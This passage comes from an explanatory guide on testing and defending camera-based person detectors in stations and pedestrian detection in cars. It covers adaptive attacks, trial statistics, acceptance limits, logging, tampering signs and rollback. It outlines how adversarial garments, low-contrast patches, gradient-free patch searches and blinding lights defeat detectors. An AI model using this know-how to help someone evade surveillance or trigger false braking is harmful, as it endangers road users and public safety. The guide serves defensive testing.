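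The car maker can avoid some of this trade-off by matching the strength of the car's response to the strength of the evidence. A single detection of a pedestrian might make the car ease off the accelerator, while hard braking would require more detections or support from another sensor.

### Comparing sensors

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning sign. If the visible detector finds 95% of people, the thermal one finds 90%, and their misses are independent, they would disagree about an ordinary passenger 14% of the time, which is too often to raise an alert each time.

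An alert after six disagreements in ten looks would be more practical. It would flag about 0.1% of ordinary passengers and 98% of people whose jacket hid them from the visible-light camera in 90% of looks. Real looks are not fully independent, so the operator has to measure both rates on site. The comparison also requires a second set of cameras, and the heated T-shirt described earlier could defeat it by hiding the wearer from both sets.

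The camera itself can provide some protection. Kühr and colleagues showed on a test bench that high dynamic range imaging reduces the effect of blinding light. One way to produce such an image is to merge pictures taken with different settings, so that detail lost in one may survive in another. Kühr and colleagues also note that methods for combining camera images with map data already exist, but that researchers have hardly explored whether information sent electronically to the car by digital signalling units could improve security.

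### Human review

A person can recognise a patterned jacket or a poster immediately, but someone has to look at the image. Reviewing 200 alerts a day at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes. Reviewers are more likely to catch a false match if they compare the two faces before they see the score.

To find missed people, reviewers have to watch footage that produced no alert. If the software misses 5% of passengers, a random sample of 100 passengers has a 99.4% chance of including at least one miss. But random samples are a poor way to catch a rare attacker. If one passenger in 100,000 wears an adversarial garment, a reviewer who checks 100 a day would find one about every 1,000 days, so reviewers should also see the tracks that the other checks flagged.

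In the car, review comes after the event. It can identify a poster that has caused three cars to brake and protect the fourth.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence may stop every published pattern only because nobody designed those patterns to defeat it. In an adaptive test, the attacker is given the model, the defence and its settings, and must design a new attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) likewise requires certificates to hold even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

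Zhang and colleagues attacked their own filter in three ways. One attack calculated gradients through the filter and the detector together. Another added a penalty for anything the filter would detect. The third kept the pattern's contrast below the filter's threshold. When the filter protected an ordinary detector, the first two attacks left AP at about 72%, but the third reduced it to 59%. When the detector behind the filter had been trained against faint noise, AP was at least 88% under all three attacks. Low-contrast patterns that pass the filter are similar to the faint noise used in that training.

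Li and colleagues tested ten earlier defences that do not use adversarial training. Against garment patterns designed with each defence in mind, none gave an AP above 6%. One of the ten, the filter NAPGuard, gave the same type of detector an average AP of 86% on ready-made patches in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. Under Li and colleagues' adaptive attacks, the AP was 47% with a held patch and about 2% with a repeating garment pattern. The two studies used different patches and pictures, but such a large difference is strong evidence that NAPGuard's score on ready-made patches is a poor guide to its performance against a determined attacker.

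A defence may survive an adaptive test only because it is difficult to analyse. Zheng and colleagues found PAD relatively resistant and attribute this partly to its complexity, which makes gradients hard to calculate. But some attacks don't need gradients. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports an attack that adjusts a patch using only the detector's confidence scores and suppressed detection in 77.5% of cases under the paper's own test rules. A tester should therefore try at least one attack that works without gradients, and record how long they ran each attempt before giving up.

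### What a small test can show

Suppose an attack has a true success rate p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a success | True rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
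| 299 | 1% |

An attack that fails in ten trials may still work one time in four. Showing that its success rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a success. If one trial succeeds, the total needed rises to 473, and if two succeed, to 628.

The trials also have to be independent, so 300 walks by ten volunteers may provide little more information than ten walks. A supplier must not repeat a failed test until it passes, because a product exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing once by luck and about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts.

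Even if a defence stops every attack in a test, the result applies only to similar attacks. Suppose one pattern in 1,000 defeats a detector every time. A tester who tries 299 random patterns has a 74% chance of finding none that works, and might then report that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. An attacker can search thousands of patterns on a surrogate model, print the best one and use it every day. If that pattern also defeats the real detector, the attack will succeed almost every time.

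Once a tester has searched for the strongest attack available, the calculation still gives a useful limit for the pattern found, under the conditions tested. Running more trials does not extend that limit to patterns designed later.

### Acceptance at the station and in the car

The operator and the car maker should set their limits before testing, so that the results cannot influence them. These limits are illustrative.

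| Test | Highest acceptable rate | Smallest test that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Station: no camera tracks a walker in plain clothes | 1% of walks | 299 walks, no failures |
| Station: no camera tracks a walker in a garment designed against the installed detectors | 10% of walks | 29 walks, no failures |
| Car: hard braking for a false pedestrian | 1% of drive-pasts | 299 drive-pasts, no failures |
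| Car: hitting a dummy whose clothing hides it from the detector | 5% of runs | 59 runs, no failures |

A reasonable choice for the station is a detector trained against patches and noise, plus a second camera at another angle running a different detector. Software can also flag tracks that end away from an exit. Certificates for small patches add little protection against attacks that use clothing. The operator should repeat the tests with the defences switched off to identify any that make no measurable difference and so are not worth their cost.

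These measures protect detection and tracking more than face matching. In Mansfield's test, an older NeoFace version set to the station's threshold missed 21% of the passes made by people on the watchlist, although nobody was trying to hide. A wanted passenger may therefore leave without an alert even if the system passes every garment test. The senior officer who authorises the deployment should accept the remaining risk in a written statement that includes the miss rate. The supplier and the tester provide evidence, but neither should make that decision.

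The car in this example has one front camera, so its maker has to decide whether to add lidar. With lidar, the car can brake hard when the lidar measures a solid object ahead, and slow gently when only the camera detects one. An attacker would then need to fool the lidar too to cause hard braking. In the earlier risk table, a projected pedestrian scored 11 points for difficulty. If the attack now takes several experts and several pieces of purpose-built equipment, it scores 18, and the risk falls from 5 to 4. The risk remains high because the possible injuries are just as severe.

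The 1% limit for the car would still allow five sudden stops a day if 500 cars of this model passed a poster daily. A limit of 0.01% would reduce that to one every 20 days, but showing that the car meets it would take 29,956 drive-pasts without a failure. Simulation can supply many of those runs if track tests confirm that it predicts the car's behaviour. An executive with the authority to stop sales should accept the remaining risk and set a date for reviewing it, and the maker should keep the decision with the file for the approval authority.

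### What to log

Investigators need to be able to reconstruct what the software received and why it acted. For each alert, sudden braking or failed check, the log should contain:

- the original frames from several seconds before and after
- the camera, time, exposure settings and result of any signature check
- the versions and hashes of the model, filter and camera firmware
- confidence scores, including those just below the threshold, and track histories
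- the output of each sensor before the software combined them
- what the operator, driver or vehicle did next.

Routine tracks need only a short summary. At one kilobyte each, summaries of 500,000 tracks a day take up about 500 megabytes, far less than video. They still record people's movements, so they need a deletion date and the same protection against theft as the footage. The operator should store logs on a separate system that a camera administrator cannot edit.

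### Signs of tampering or evasion

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | Possible attack | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera's count falls while the ticket gates' count does not | Dirt, glare, moved camera | Blinding or replaced video | View the neighbouring camera and signature log |
| Sensors disagree about one person for several seconds | Heavy coat, crowding | Adversarial garment | Have an operator watch the clip |
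| Several cars brake at the same empty spot | Shadow, reflection | Poster or projector | Inspect the site by day and at night |
| Errors with one kind of object rise after an update | Too few training pictures | Poisoned data or altered model | Compare hashes and run the previous version |

Thresholds for these warnings must account for the number of sites being monitored. Suppose cars brake falsely once in 10,000 passes, so that a site with 1,000 passes a week has an average of 0.1 false brakings a week. Three or more in a week would occur by chance at about one site in 6,500, so a maker that monitors 100,000 sites would get around 15 false warnings a week. Five or more would occur by chance at about one site in 13 million and would justify an immediate visit.

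A system that has gone months without a warning may still be vulnerable to attack. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that a system may appear stable until someone switches on a garment like the heated T-shirt. Staff should therefore run unannounced tests, and managers should check whether the warnings reach the right person.

### When the picture cannot be trusted

If a station camera fails a check, staff can switch to another camera or send someone to look. They should preserve the frames and logs before restarting anything, because a restart may erase them.

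A car needs a fallback that is not itself dangerous. If a bright light always caused an emergency stop, anyone with a lamp could stop traffic. The car can instead warn the driver, leave a larger gap and slow down while relying on its other sensors. Braking to a stop from 25 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared takes 12.5 seconds and 156 metres, which gives the vehicles behind time to respond. A driverless car should then look for a safe place to stop. A car with only a camera may have to stop sooner, which is another reason for a second sensor.

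If the cause appears to be an actively exploited flaw in a camera or recorder, the operator should tell the manufacturer immediately. The manufacturer may have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Rolling back and retesting

To return to an earlier model, for instance after suspected poisoning, the supplier needs the old parameter file and the thresholds, filter settings and image processing software that were used with it. The supplier should rehearse the change before an emergency. The old model may have faults that the newer one fixed, so the supplier should test it against the saved attacks before relying on it.

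Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a fault that the tests missed. Suppose a new model causes one false stop every 10,000 kilometres and each car drives 50 kilometres a day. A fleet of 100,000 cars would have 500 false stops a day. If the maker first sends the update to 1,000 cars, those cars would have about five false stops a day, and the maker could halt the release.

Any change to the model, camera, firmware, image processing, threshold or prompt can alter the results, even if the supplier calls it minor. After each change, the supplier can rerun the saved patterns and repeat a few walks or drive-pasts. If the model or a defence has changed, a tester also has to design new attacks against that version, because an attacker will do the same.
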